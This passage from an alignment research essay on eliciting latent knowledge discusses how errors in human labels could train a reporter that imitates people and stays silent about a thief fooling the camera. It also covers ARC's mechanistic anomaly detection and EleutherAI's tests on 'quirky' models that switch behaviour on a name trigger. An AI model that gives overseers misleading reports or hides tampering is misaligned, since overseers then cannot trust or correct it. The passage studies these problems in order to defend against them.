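The first of these should work well against Markov violations, because nobody would call 0.75 unambiguously worse than 0.80. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may also be too forgiving. If the diamond is safe, a 10% estimate of its safety may not be unambiguously worse than a 90% one. Their solution is to draw one definite state of affairs from the predictor's beliefs and ask about that, so the answer is yes or no.

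Searching for influential examples would probably not help. That method suits rare, large mistakes, but a Markov violation affects every label slightly, so it leaves no outliers to find.

When the labels are yes or no, confident errors matter most. If people label only the cases they feel 99% sure of, but are right about 97% of them, 300 of 10,000 labels will be wrong. The experiments are mildly reassuring, since people's answers about causal networks are usually too close to 50%, and overly cautious people will skip questions instead of mislabelling them. Base-rate neglect is more worrying because it can make people confident in the wrong answer, as when someone reads a positive mammogram as an 80% chance of cancer and the correct figure is 5%.

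### Telling beliefs from errors

A result about preferences suggests that developers can't identify and remove the errors in people's answers using the answers alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number, according to how much she wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all her rationality and biases. An AI that watches her sees only the behaviour, p(R).

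For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. The AI therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if it can predict everything the person will do. Regret is the shortfall from the best she could have got. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

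One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations that take very little to specify once we have the behaviour itself:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does by rote.
- She wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational about it.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

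They argue that a sensible explanation would be more complex than these, because it would also have to specify which of her habits are biases. Her behaviour alone doesn't determine that paying more for better chocolate is a preference while paying more after seeing a high number is a bias. They conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. They think people share such assumptions, because people often agree on when someone is being irrational.

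Armstrong and Mindermann write about preferences, but we can make the same construction for beliefs. Take the person who answers 0.80 and 0.70:

| What she believes | How she gets her answers |
|---|---|
| The stated network, which implies 0.75 both times | Imagines a few typical cases |
| A network with an extra arrow, which implies 0.80 and 0.70 | Calculates exactly |
| The probabilities are 0.20 and 0.30 | Reports one minus what she believes |
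| Nothing | Recites two numbers |

Psychologists have used repeated answers to separate the first explanation from the second. These answers are also behavioural data, and they help only because psychologists already assume that the mind works in one of a few plausible ways. That assumption is reasonable, but psychologists can't derive it from the answers.

The same ambiguity affects the meanings of words. "The diamond is safe" could mean that the diamond is in the vault, in which case people are wrong whenever a thief fools the camera, or that the camera shows a diamond, in which case they are never wrong. Both readings fit every label, and the second needs no account of human error. A reporter trained to agree with people could learn the second reading, and would then behave just like a human simulator.

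One good reply to the original argument is that it would also count against physics. We could explain every event in history by supposing that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that then happens. Physicists don't take this seriously, and a simple set of laws may well be shorter than the list. Similarly, a sensible account of a person's wants and biases may be the simplest way to generate her behaviour. One of the paper's authors has accepted that the claim about sensible explanations has much weaker formal support than the claim about absurd ones. But the reply doesn't deal with the reversed explanation, in which a person wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans backwards, because that explanation is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

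Beliefs are also easier to check than preferences. If we assume that people are mostly right about ordinary things in plain view, we can look in the vault and reject the view that they believe the opposite of what they say. We have no comparable check for what they want. The check on beliefs is least useful where an AI knows about tampering that people can't detect.

### Clear questions and corrected answers

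The simplest change is to ask only about clear-cut facts, as Christiano and colleagues already do. For example, the diamond is clearly gone if a thief quickly swaps it for a fake, but there is no clear-cut answer to whether it is still there if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years.

Restricting questions to clear-cut facts is the best response to the possibility that people have no standing network, because a clear-cut fact will mean the same in any model they build. The restriction doesn't make training produce an honest reporter, because a human simulator gets clear questions wrong as readily as unclear ones. It also excludes questions that people will want to ask, including many about why something happened.

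Developers could instead model human error and subtract it from the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. That work also showed that if an AI treats mistakes as random noise, it will conclude that a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake wanted the result. Markov violations are similarly consistent, so collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

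Corrections based on the best current models of causal judgment might remove much of the error. The Bayesian mutation sampler's typical error on average answers is 2.7 points. If a correction based on it left errors of that size, the advantage of copying people would fall from 97 bits to about 28 over 10,000 questions. This estimate is optimistic because Kolvoort and colleagues fitted so many parameters. The correction could also remove knowledge, as with the doctor's 0.78. Before applying a correction, developers should tell people the value of the suspected hidden variable and see whether the gap disappears.

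Richer models of human concepts, such as programs that build a network for each situation, would better describe what a question means in an unfamiliar case. But they would work better as human simulators as well as targets for translation. A more flexible model also allows more ways to explain the same answers as beliefs or as errors.

Another option is to require only approximate independence, as the theorem about natural latents allows. In the example with 0.80 and 0.70, the information one effect carries about the other, once the cause is known, is also 0.0067 nats. This is about 1% of the uncertainty in the answer. We could reasonably ignore it in a theory of shared concepts, but less easily in training, because the same amount recurs with every label.

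### Giving people a network

Developers could stop guessing at the network in people's heads and ask them to write one down. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) tested BARD, a system that a US intelligence research agency had funded to help analysts do this. Its users choose variables, draw arrows and enter probabilities, and the software calculates the consequences. They work in small groups, where members first work alone and then compare and revise their networks.

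The experiment began with 256 people, 198 in 25 teams that used BARD and 58 working alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks they wrote reports on three problems, and markers gave points for correct probabilities and for the reasons behind them. The teams' average score was higher by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores, with the largest difference on the one problem that required explaining away.

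These effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams with individuals, so some of the advantage may have come from working together. About half of the participants also dropped out. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020) reports a smaller experiment in which everyone worked alone. On three problems, the 29 people who used the network software got 48% of the marks for explicit questions, compared with 20% for the 30 who had a blank document and general advice about probability. The software group also had more training, 3.5 hours against 1.5. The network seems to help even without teamwork, though its users still lost more than half of the marks.

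For a reporter's training labels, this would mainly correct arithmetic errors. If the software calculates 0.75 in both cases, there is no error for the reporter to copy. It might help even more if people have no standing network, because the diagram they make would give the AI a definite set of variables to translate into, and it wouldn't have to find one in their heads.

The software would help less if people know more than they can draw. The doctor who leaves the strain out of her diagram would get 0.75 from the software, which is worse than her own 0.78. The software also can't add what nobody has thought of. *Individuals vs. BARD* compares it to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly if people enter the ones they believe. A thief's trick missing from the diagram would still fool people and any reporter that relied on the diagram. The test problems also supplied all the probabilities,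 whereas people who label an AI's predictions would have to estimate their own.

### Flagging unusual reasons

Another approach avoids translation. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed asking whether an AI predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason. It would work in two steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and find an explanation, in terms of the AI's internal computation, of why the AI predicts this appearance.
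2. In a new case where the AI predicts that the diamond will appear, check whether the same explanation still applies.

In a detailed physical model, the usual explanation for why the diamond appears on video might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one moment to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but this explanation no longer holds. Detecting the swap this way doesn't require people to understand the trick or the AI to have a word for "diamond".

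One suggested test uses the Game of Life. Two sensors are far apart on the grid. In every training example, a single moving object passes both, so the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first. A successful method would flag a case in which two separate objects happened to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart.

This proposal uses no model of how people reason, so none of the three ways the network assumption might fail would affect it. It still relies on people's judgment to collect examples without undetected tampering and to decide how detailed the usual explanation should be. If the explanation includes the vault's present locks, a better lock will set off a false alarm, but if it includes too little, a clever theft may count as normal. The point about detail is an inference, but it suggests that the proposal still depends on some human concepts, because people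 must choose what to call normal.

The harder problems are technical. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "explanation" in this sense, and finding such an explanation for a large model may be impractical. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also considers whether an AI could produce the same prediction in two very different ways that no efficient method could tell apart.

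Tests on language models have given mixed results. The research group EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with Bob (*MAD research update*). A detector has to notice when a model has switched to Bob's way of answering, without labelled examples of the switch. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that some detectors did very well on some tasks but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when little is at stake. The test is easier than the vault in one respect, because the researchers themselves built the two ways of answering into the models.

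*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the center's proposal is now "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The center now hopes to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen, and then to train the model until the estimate is low enough. This requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, as good or bad. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda, and favours an AI that keeps its users safe and leaves hard questions to their later judgment. But someone still has to define "safe" in a way that applies when people can't follow what the AI is doing, which is the problem translation was meant to solve.
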